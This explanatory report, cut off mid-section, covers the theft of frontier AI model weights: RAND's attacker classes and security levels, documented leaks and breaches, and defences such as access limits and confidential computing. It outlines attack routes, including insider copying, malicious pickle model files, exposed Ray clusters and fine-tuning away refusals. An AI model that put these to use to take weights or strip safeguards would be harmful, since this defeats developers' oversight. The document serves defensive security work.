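# Theft of AI Model Weights and the Security of Frontier Models

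## What model weights are and which attackers to plan for

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well, so the weights come to hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file, suitable hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture (the layout of the calculations that use the weights) can run the model without the maker's permission or awareness.

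OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers therefore keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer can then refuse some requests, watch for misuse and switch the model off. It has none of these controls over a stolen copy of the weights. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published the standard reference on preventing such theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues.

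### What a thief gains from the file

Stealing a model mainly saves the thief money and time. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens at 2024 prices. A token is a fragment of a word, and three words make about four tokens. At that rate, the money that trained GPT-4 would pay for more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. The training figures leave out talent and infrastructure, as Nevo pointed out in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024).

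Theft also removes the safeguards on a model. The developer can monitor use only through its own API, and a thief can use fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

The large size of model weights helps defenders somewhat. RAND estimates that the weights of frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable of their time, take up terabytes. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, and sending that much over a steady one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. A security team could notice such a transfer if it was alert.

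RAND gives two reasons for concentrating on the weights rather than on a laboratory's code, architecture or training data. First, the weights combine all the expensive inputs (computing power, data and research), so a thief who has them doesn't need to supply any of those inputs. Second, the weights are easier to guard. An engineer can memorise an architecture, many colleagues need to know it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights anyway. Training data come largely from public sources or commercial brokers, so the laboratory never had exclusive control of them. But hardly anyone needs to read the whole weights file, because staff can use a model through an interface that returns answers without revealing the weights.

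That argument does not cover research know-how, which a later RAND report discusses. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen training technique gives an advantage that carries over to every later model. The technique is of little use without computing power, data and engineers. Using stolen weights takes far fewer resources, so the list of plausible thieves is longer. A criminal group, for example, could use a stolen model but would have little direct use for a training recipe.

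Copying the file also differs from distillation, though public debate often confuses the two. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes distillation as training a second model on the outputs of a first, so that the "student" picks up the "teacher's" abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones. A rival can do it without permission and without a break-in, by sending the model questions and training on the answers. The rival gets a different file that behaves somewhat like the original, and still has to pay for the training.

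### How RAND ranks attackers and defences

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and frontier AI companies, along with independent AI specialists and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, it sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and listed 38 ways to reach the weights, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. The team included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented on the method thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that remain secret.

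The experts then rated the feasibility of each route for each class of attacker from 1 to 5. They revised the scores over several rounds and debated them at in-person workshops. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on fewer than half of the routes, so the final scores are rough summaries of the experts' opinions, not true averages.

Each score concerns a single operation by the most capable attackers in a class against an average technology company with only basic defences. "Success" means that the step brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a score of 5 does not predict theft. Repeated attempts raise the odds above what any one score indicates. RAND also suspects that its assessment is too low, because many of the state operations its interviewees knew of have never become public.

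The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on the scores. Each protective measure is added at the lowest level whose matching attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks (a score above 1). The lists were then adjusted in consultation with the experts. Eight of the 38 routes are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but open to OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only worried about criminals may not have considered them.

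| Class | Typical attackers | Staff and time | Budget | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers firing at random targets | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
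| OC3 | Leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies; disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; an insider already has access | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber powers |
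| OC5 | The most capable states, in their handful of top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations |

RAND says that SL1 to SL4 will "likely" stop their attackers, but only that SL5 could plausibly be claimed to do so. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, disagreed about details of SL3, and held incompatible views of SL4 and SL5.

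OC3 awkwardly combines a lone employee with a ten-person criminal team. RAND groups them because robust defence against either costs about the same. Nevo illustrated the insider risk to Rodriguez and Harris with a calculation. Suppose 50 employees can read the full weights, and the head of the laboratory is 98 per cent sure that each will not leak them. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

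Each level describes which attackers a system can stop, but not which level a given model needs. RAND states this outright, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pose the question conditionally, asking what an organisation would need if it wanted to protect something against an attacker of a given strength. Choosing a level requires judging how much harm a stolen model could do, and in whose hands. A model that could not help anyone do serious damage may be fine at SL2, even if it was expensive to train.

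Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), published in 2023, lists model theft as one risk among several, alongside poisoned training data and malicious prompts, and sets out general principles for extending ordinary security practice to AI. A 2023 report from the Google AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, includes exfiltration as one of six kinds of attack on AI systems. Both documents are useful as checklists, but neither ranks attackers by staff, time and money, so a security team cannot use them to work out whether defences that would stop a criminal gang would fail against an intelligence agency.

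### The case for planning against states

Moving from SL3 to SL4 means defending against states as well as criminals and insiders. At SL4, security starts to require major changes to data centres and working habits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for this move in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

A rival who copies the file containing a finished model's weights gets the product of all the money, talent and years of work behind it. Aschenbrenner concedes that this hardly mattered for GPT-4, because its weights would have done little for China without the methods used to train it. He worries instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do intellectual work as well as people can. He thought AGI was a serious possibility by about 2027, and expected the still more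 capable systems after it to decide military competition between states.

Aschenbrenner then points to publicly known examples of what states can already do. They have hacked phones without the owner clicking anything, infiltrated an atomic programme whose computers had no outside connection, and stolen 22 million US security clearance files. All this happened while AGI was nobody's priority. He expects governments to commit billions of dollars and thousands of people to getting AGI once they see what it would be worth.

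He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research, just before its developers start using it to build its successors. A country that had been far behind could immediately start doing the same. The leader would lose the margin that might have allowed extra months of safety work, and both sides would race.

Work on protection against a determined state has to start early, because it needs new hardware and differently designed computing clusters, which take years to develop. A laboratory that waits until it has a dangerous model must then either carry on unprotected or stop while its security catches up. Aschenbrenner thinks companies cannot do this alone, because they lack the state's power to vet employees and threaten prison for leaks, and its knowledge of how other states attack. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China would probably still get the weights if it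 made them its first priority, even if companies made an all-out effort to protect them, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below ten per cent.

The evidence for some of these steps is stronger than for others. The past intrusions happened, and RAND agrees that parts of the highest level may take years to put in place. The claim that states will make AI laboratories their top target is a forecast, and Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had probably not done so yet. The research scenario also requires more than the stolen weights. A single answer from a stolen model takes little computing power, but running thousands of automated researchers around the clock takes a large computing cluster. Only thieves with such a cluster could carry out the worst case, which in practice means major states and perhaps a few companies.

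### Objections and replies

Some experts RAND consulted thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought SL3 was enough against any attacker. RAND itself judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. A model that serves paying customers has to be reachable from the internet, and the surest way to isolate it is to end that service, which no company will want to do.

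This argument is persuasive about OC5 and about models on public sale. It is less persuasive about states in general, because the scale puts them in two classes, OC4 and OC5, whose budgets differ by a factor of a hundred. The top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while only a handful of targets ever attract an OC5 operation. A laboratory should expect to face OC4 first, and RAND applied the phrase "currently not possible" only to SL5. Isolation is also more realistic for a model that a laboratory uses only in its own research.

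Partial protection is still useful. In *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 essay, a member of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research observes that the leading cyber powers would not want terrorists to have a dangerous model either. A state that steals one might use it, perhaps share it with allies, and guard it. If it matters how many parties hold the model, shutting out each weaker class of attacker helps even while the strongest can still get in. The reasoning is sound, but it concedes the case Aschenbrenner cares about most, theft by a leading state.

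Another objection is that such security would cripple research. The same Apollo Research essay describes researchers having to wait for approval before they run experiments or adopt tools. They may be unable to export large results, in case the data reveal too much about the weights, and they can discuss ideas with fewer colleagues. Safety research may suffer more than capabilities research, since much of it involves testing how the most powerful available model responds, which requires wide access.

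Aschenbrenner answers that the United States would do better to build its lead at 90 per cent of full speed and keep it than to lose it all to theft. He sees this as a commons problem, because a laboratory that slows down by 10 per cent on its own falls behind its competitors, but the country gains if they all do. He adds that tightening security gradually hurts less than an emergency crackdown later.

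The 90-to-nothing comparison is too favourable to Aschenbrenner's argument. He gives no measurement behind the 10 per cent, and the Apollo Research author expects the slowdown to be large. The "nothing" is also a worst case, because the leader stays ahead if rivals steal only some of the work some of the time. Among the measures for the top two security levels, RAND's experts disagreed most about those that reduce productivity and collaboration. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

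Better engineering can remove part of the conflict. Researchers who work through a restricted interface do not need the weights file itself, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an attempt to specify the top security level for AI data centres with productivity in view. The Apollo Research author calls the remaining burden minimal for anyone building technology that might do extreme harm. That seems right for such technology, but the argument gives the seller of a fairly harmless model no reason to accept the same burden.

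A third doubt, which events since 2024 have strengthened, is that stealing weights may save an attacker very little time. Rivals can learn a great deal from a model's answers without breaking into anything, and models with freely downloadable weights trail the best closed ones by months.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory on the distillation of American models. They accuse six firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of using millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government probably knew. According to the agencies, the firms spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers, switched routes automatically when a provider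 blocked them, and used "transfer stations", grey-market relays that hide where a request comes from. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the firms' development strategy and conclude that it has made their models significantly faster and cheaper to build.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, saying that they lacked any factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic's own findings also support the American case. In February it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the six firms. Traffic through the relays is weaker evidence. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that professors, students, software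 developers and hobbyists also pay for them because American companies do not offer their services in China.

If the agencies are right, a competitor can get much of a frontier model's commercial value without stealing the model, though not all of it. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that distillers end up with similar, cheaper models that lack the originals' full capabilities, as the Washington Examiner reported in *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also warned that distillers can strip out safety protections, so a distilled copy can pose one of the same dangers as a stolen one.

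In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo replies that a model that can help someone do something terrible is still dangerous even if its developer has a better one a few months later. That is true, but it leaves out freely available models. Once one of those can do the same harm, protecting the original model's weights no longer prevents it. Weight security then only delays the harm by some months, and how much this helps depends on whether anyone uses that time, for example to fix the software flaws that such a model could find.

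The objection is weakest for models that a laboratory never offers to the public, because outsiders cannot train on their answers. A rival who wants such a model has to steal the weights or the know-how to rebuild it. The automated researcher in Aschenbrenner's worst case could well be a model of this kind. He estimates that in that case a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, while a lead of one or two months would leave none.

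## How weights and laboratory secrets have been taken or exposed

RAND sorts its 38 attack routes into nine categories. A theft usually requires several routes in sequence, such as a stolen password to enter the network and then a software flaw to reach the server that holds the weights.

| Category | Routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a flaw that the target has not patched; finding a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not know about |
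| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into revealing passwords; guessing passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws in login software; backdoors in security products |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings; a second, less protected copy of the data |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software; distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; picking up a computer's stray signals |
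| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in an office; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised suppliers, equipment or outside code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; placing a candidate in a job; misuse of approved access |

Eight of these routes are realistic only for OC4 or OC5 attackers. Some routes on the list, such as a military takeover or a standing supply of zero-days, clearly require a state's resources. Others cost less than many security professionals realise. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

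### Approved access

The clearest leaks of weights so far required no hacking. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and gave the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan (James Vincent, *Meta's Powerful AI Language Model Has Leaked Online*, The Verge, 2023). Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files had already spread too widely for this to work. Within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. RAND counts this as the one definite case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

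In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread because the release had so little protection, and they warned of fraud, malware and harassment. They asked how the company had assessed the risks beforehand.

More careful vetting would not have helped much. If Meta had approved 500 people and been 99 per cent sure that each would keep the files private, the chance of no leak would still have been below 1 per cent. Keeping the files on Meta's own servers and letting researchers query the model there would have prevented this leak. But it would also have ruled out much of the research, because studying or modifying a model's internal workings generally requires the weights.

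Mistral, a French AI company, lost a model in a similar way. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it, as Carl Franzen reported in *Mistral CEO Confirms "Leak" of New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024). The file contained weights, compressed by rounding each number to fewer bits. Mensch called it an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2, and this may be why RAND qualifies its count of such leaks as "arguably two".

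Mistral had watermarked the file. A watermark can help a company recognise its model and perhaps trace the leaker, but it does not stop anyone from copying or running the model. To prevent the leak, Mistral would have had to host the model itself or supply it on hardware that kept the weights encrypted even from the customer.

### An insider at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that made graphics processors more efficient at machine learning. He took secrets about Google's AI chips and the networking hardware that connects them, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). The charges did not concern model weights.

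Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). At the time, he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

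According to the 2024 indictment, he avoided detection by pasting text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Monitoring for sensitive files leaving the network can miss text copied into a new document. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have stopped this, and an insider-threat programme, which RAND includes from SL3, might have detected his other work.

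The same method would not work for weights, because a frontier model takes up terabytes and is too large to paste into a notes application, while two thousand pages of plain text take up only a few megabytes. The case therefore supports RAND's view that weights are easier to guard than designs. It also shows that a laboratory can lose valuable secrets without losing its weights.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). On 20 August the judge acquitted him on the espionage counts and upheld the trade secret convictions. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that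 Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

Each remaining count carries a maximum of ten years in prison. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). By October he was appealing his conviction. That month the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, Zhisuan, and on the Beijing start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its partnerships.

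After the August ruling, Ding's case fits RAND's OC3 class better than state espionage, because he was an employee who stole for his own business, though commentators often cite it as an example of Chinese state espionage against AI companies.

### Break-ins at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The breach became public only in July 2024, when Cade Metz reported it in the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*.

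Tighter security around the weights would have made no difference here. Stronger login checks on the messaging system might have kept the hacker out, but OpenAI has not explained how the hacker got in. Restricting technical discussions to the people who needed them would have reduced the loss either way, though it would have made collaboration harder.

The second break-in was authorised bug-hunting, and much more is known about it. In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, described how they had reached an internal OpenAI code repository with help from Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's public support forum runs on software called Discourse, which used a faulty library to process uploaded images. The researchers took control of the forum's server by uploading a specially made image (Bradbury, 2026, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*).

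A flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets people use one account for several services, then gave the researchers access to the accounts of anyone who had logged in to the forum, both on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. One of those people was an OpenAI employee whose Codex account was connected to the company's internal code. The researchers used that account to propose a harmless change, as proof that they had got in, and avoided looking at sensitive data. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after their first report and paid them $6,500.

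The researchers accessed code, and Bradbury does not report that they accessed any weights. But code can reveal where a company keeps its weights and how its systems check permissions, so this could well count as a successful step under RAND's definition. Patching the forum could not rule out such an attack, because the flaw also affected dozens of other major services. It would have been safer to ensure that a login from a public forum could never open an employee's work account.

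The timing matters for RAND's feasibility scores. The researchers entered the repository less than 72 hours after they began investigating the image flaw. Claude Opus 4.8 had helped them find the flaw but could not turn it into a reliable attack on a standard Discourse installation. When Anthropic released Opus 5, they had a working attack overnight.

Three people working for three days spent nine person-days, well within the several weeks that RAND allows a lone OC2 hacker. The comparison somewhat understates their skill and preparation, because they were specialists who had begun looking for flaws at AI companies months earlier. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the scores that experts set in 2024. RAND tells defenders to start assuming at SL3 that attackers may have zero-days. If AI models now let attackers with OC2 resources find and exploit a new flaw in days, some measures that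 RAND reserves for SL3 belong at SL2.

RAND warned that the feasibility of some routes could change substantially, so the scores need updating. OpenAI has also had to revise its estimates. After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks.

AI models are useful for finding and exploiting software flaws, but much less useful for an armed break-in. Defenders can also use the models to find flaws first, and Brockman lists this among OpenAI's measures. But defenders still have to install every fix, because an attacker needs only one missed flaw.

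### Data left open by mistake

Some companies have exposed their data without being attacked. In 2023 Hillai Ben-Sasson and Ronny Greenberg of the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a link to some image-recognition models on the code-sharing site GitHub. The link was supposed to open one set of files, but it opened an entire storage account with 38 terabytes of private data (*38TB of Data Accidentally Exposed by Microsoft AI Researchers*, 2023). The account held backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

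The link had been public since 2020 and was set to expire in 2051. It also let visitors change and delete files, so an attacker could have tampered with the models Microsoft was offering to the public. Wiz did not report any secret frontier model in the account, but 38 terabytes is many times the size of one. A read-only link that was limited to the intended folder and expired after a few weeks would have avoided the problem.

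DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the simpler mistake of leaving a database on the open internet with no password. Gal Nagli, also of Wiz, found it in January 2025 and reported it in *Wiz Research Uncovers Exposed DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information*. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's services, and a visitor could take full control of it. A password or a firewall rule would have prevented this. The logs did not contain weights, and DeepSeek had already published those of its best-known model, R1, for anyone to download.

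Neither case required a capable attacker. Nagli's team found the DeepSeek database within minutes of starting to look. Both were failures of basic practices that RAND expects a company to have in place by SL2. Expensive protections for the weights would not have corrected either failure.

### Attacks on computing clusters

Weights are also exposed on the clusters of machines that companies use to train and run models. Many companies manage these clusters with Ray, an open-source program from Anyscale that divides computing jobs among machines. Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not require a password, so anyone who could reach it over the internet could run code on the whole cluster.

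Security researchers reported this as a vulnerability in 2023, but Anyscale disputed it. The company said Ray's purpose is to run code that users submit, and it instructed customers in its documentation to keep Ray inside a trusted network. Many scanning tools did not warn about the flaw because the public vulnerability database listed it as disputed.

*ShadowRay* (2024), by the security company Oligo, found that attackers had been exploiting a vulnerability in Ray, an open-source framework for running AI workloads, since at least September 2023. They took over clusters in several industries and used many of them to mine cryptocurrency. The machines held database passwords, private keys and access tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. Some also held AI models, which the attackers could have copied or altered. Oligo did not name any frontier laboratory among the victims.

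*ShadowRay 2.0* (Oligo, 2025) describes a second wave, in which attackers used the same flaw to turn clusters into a network that spread itself to other clusters. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand when the first campaign became known.

Anyscale was right that customers had ignored its instructions. But users often skip instructions, so a product that relies on them for security will often be insecure. The second campaign makes Ray's lack of a password hard to defend. Ray's developers have since added optional authentication. Keeping the clusters off the public internet would have stopped both campaigns.

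### Model files that run code

AI laboratories download other people's models to test or build on, and some model files can run code on the machine that loads them. The usual cause is pickle, the standard way of saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Some of these instructions make Python call a named function, which is necessary for rebuilding complicated objects. Python does not check that the function has anything to do with the model, so an attacker can name one that runs system commands.

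Those commands run as soon as someone loads the file, with all of that person's permissions. At a laboratory, those permissions might include access to its own weights or to the passwords that protect them.

In 2024 David Cohen of the security company JFrog reported in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* that about 100 models on Hugging Face contained genuinely malicious code. One gave a remote operator control of any computer that loaded it. Some of the models may have been uploaded by security researchers as experiments.

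A larger scan by the security company Protect AI produced a much higher figure. *4M Models Scanned*, a joint announcement with Hugging Face, reports that by April 2025 Protect AI had checked 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That category includes code that is merely unusual, so the number is a poor measure of how many attackers there are. Scanners also miss some malicious models. In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, found two whose deliberately damaged pickle files Hugging Face's scanner had failed to detect. The loader ran the harmful instructions before it reached the damaged part.

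Hugging Face's safetensors format removes this risk. A safetensors file starts with a short index that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest is just the numbers, with no instructions to run. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the format in 2023 and found no serious flaw that would let a file execute code. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, still uses pickle for its own files, but since early 2025 it has by default loaded only plain data, such as weights, from them.

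Models stored in the safetensors format still carry risks. Many come with separate Python scripts that the user has to run, and those can do whatever a pickle file can. The weights may also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a certain input. Converting old files to safetensors is also risky, because the converter has to load the pickle first. *Silent Sabotage* (2024), by the security company HiddenLayer, showed how an attacker could use this to hijack Hugging Face's conversion service and send altered models to other people's repositories. Safetensors also does not keep weights secret, since anyone who copies the file can read it. A laboratory can limit the damage by opening outside models only on isolated machines with no access to its own weights.

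### What the public record leaves out

None of these cases is a proven theft of frontier weights by a state. That is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because we know about these cases from people who made them public. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu posted the files publicly. Wiz, Oligo and Hacktron published their findings, which also advertised their services, and prosecutors took Ding to court. A foreign intelligence agency that had copied a model would have strong reason to keep it secret, and the victim might never notice.

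Even a victim that notices a breach may not disclose it, as OpenAI's silence about its 2023 breach shows. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups such as state hackers go undiscovered for years, and its interviewees knew of many that never became public. The Washington Post relied on leaked documents when it reported in 2013 that American spy agencies had carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

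The gap is widest for the methods that states are best placed to use. None of the cases above involved wiretaps, stray signals or physical entry to a data centre, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible those methods are. They agreed much more about ordinary hacking, which has many known cases to learn from.

The absence of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. If someone puts the chance of such a theft at 50 per cent, and thinks one in ten would become public, hearing of none should lower their estimate only to about 47 per cent.

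## How to protect weights, from central storage to isolated networks

RAND advises laboratories to finish the measures for one security level before spending heavily on the next, because costs rise steeply from one level to the next. The exception is work with long lead times, such as new hardware. Extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for neglecting another, because a thief who finds a forgotten copy of the weights doesn't need to break into the guarded one.

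### Fewer copies and fewer people

At SL2, a laboratory keeps weights only on servers and encrypts them with keys held in a separate key management system. Staff log in with a physical security key, and the system records every access. Researchers may copy the weights to another server for an experiment, but the laboratory must protect every copy equally and either block copies that break the rules or search for them. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

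SL3 also caps the number of people with access. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through a system that limits output, at most 50 should work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy them. Limiting access reduces the risk of an insider leak. By Nevo's calculation, if the laboratory is 98 per cent sure that each person won't leak, the chance that nobody does is 13 per cent with 100 people and 67 per cent with 20.

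The experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access, partly because they meant different things by "access". An employee who can use the weights but cannot copy the file adds much less risk, so the number of people with access matters less when a good interface prevents copying.

RAND describes three kinds of interface that would satisfy SL3:

- Staff can use only functions that the security team has checked, such as sending text to the model and receiving text back.
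- Researchers can run any code they like, on a server that releases very little data.
- Researchers can do anything with the weights in an isolated room, but cannot take electronic storage in or out.

These rules most affect people who study how models work internally. Much of the popular software for debugging and interpretability research reads the full weights, so it fits none of the three.

An insider programme covers the people who still have access. RAND's version includes background checks on all employees, new screening every six months for those with access to the weights, and a simple way to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. Two people must also approve any change to sensitive code, so that a dishonest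 employee or someone using a stolen account cannot create a way to remove the weights on their own.

Anthropic introduced several such measures in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them a precaution, because Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Access to the weights requires a second person's authorisation, and binary allowlisting lets staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic counts more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Many are standard practice at security-conscious organisations, but the company describes its limit on outgoing data as more specific to protecting weights.

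From SL3 upwards, a laboratory needs independent layers of defence. A layer counts only if it should protect the weights even when all the others have failed, and testers attack each one separately. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because states may have many zero-days. If each layer had a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, two layers would both fail once in 100 attacks and four would all fail once in 10,000. But real layers often share administrators, suppliers and buildings, so one bribed administrator might defeat several.

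### Keeping weights encrypted while a model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. An attacker who controls the server can then read them from memory. Confidential computing, which RAND adds at SL4, is meant to prevent this. It typically works in four steps:

1. The laboratory encrypts the weights before sending them to the server, and keeps the key.
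2. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of the software in its protected area and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This step is called attestation.
3. The laboratory's key service checks the signature and compares the software with an approved list. If both are in order, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open.
4. The protected area decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only its answers.

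RAND would go further and have the protected area generate the key and never release it. Experts would also have to audit the approved code to make sure it cannot output the weights, because attestation confirms which program is running but does not detect flaws in it.

OpenAI called for similar protection in a May 2024 post, *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. It wanted AI chips to have their own cryptographic identities, so that weights could stay encrypted until they reached an approved chip. OpenAI also called for better isolation of networks and customers, stronger physical security at data centres, audits designed for AI, AI tools for defenders, and more research on backup defences. The post was mainly a list of what the industry needed to develop.

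Part of that list now exists. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can encrypt data moving between the chip and the host computer and shut out the cloud operator's software. But the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's own memory, because encrypting them there would slow the model too much. Access rules keep other software out of that memory, but they may not stop someone who opens the server and probes the hardware.

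In an earlier experiment cited by Jain and colleagues, researchers used a physical attack to reconstruct an entire neural network from data recorded between a computer and its graphics processor. Confidential computing encrypts that connection, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that vendors do not claim their commercial products withstand physical attacks. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key might also be able to make an unprotected machine pass attestation.

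The same draft standard identifies two weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without physical access. Blackwell relies on the host's main processor for some of its protection, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Current products also cannot stop an attacker from combining several approved operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

Confidential computing also makes responses about 10 to 20 per cent slower, and Jain and colleagues report that most models still run without it. Their software, CloakLM, scrambles how the weights are arranged in memory, so a raw copy is hard to reassemble. It needs no new hardware and barely slows the model. But anyone who takes over the server's operating system can undo the scrambling, so it is best seen as an extra obstacle.

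### Limiting how much data can leave

Egress limits can help even after an attacker has taken over a server, because the weights file is so large. A simple formula gives the time a theft would take:

time to steal = file size ÷ (daily outbound traffic × fraction usable unnoticed)

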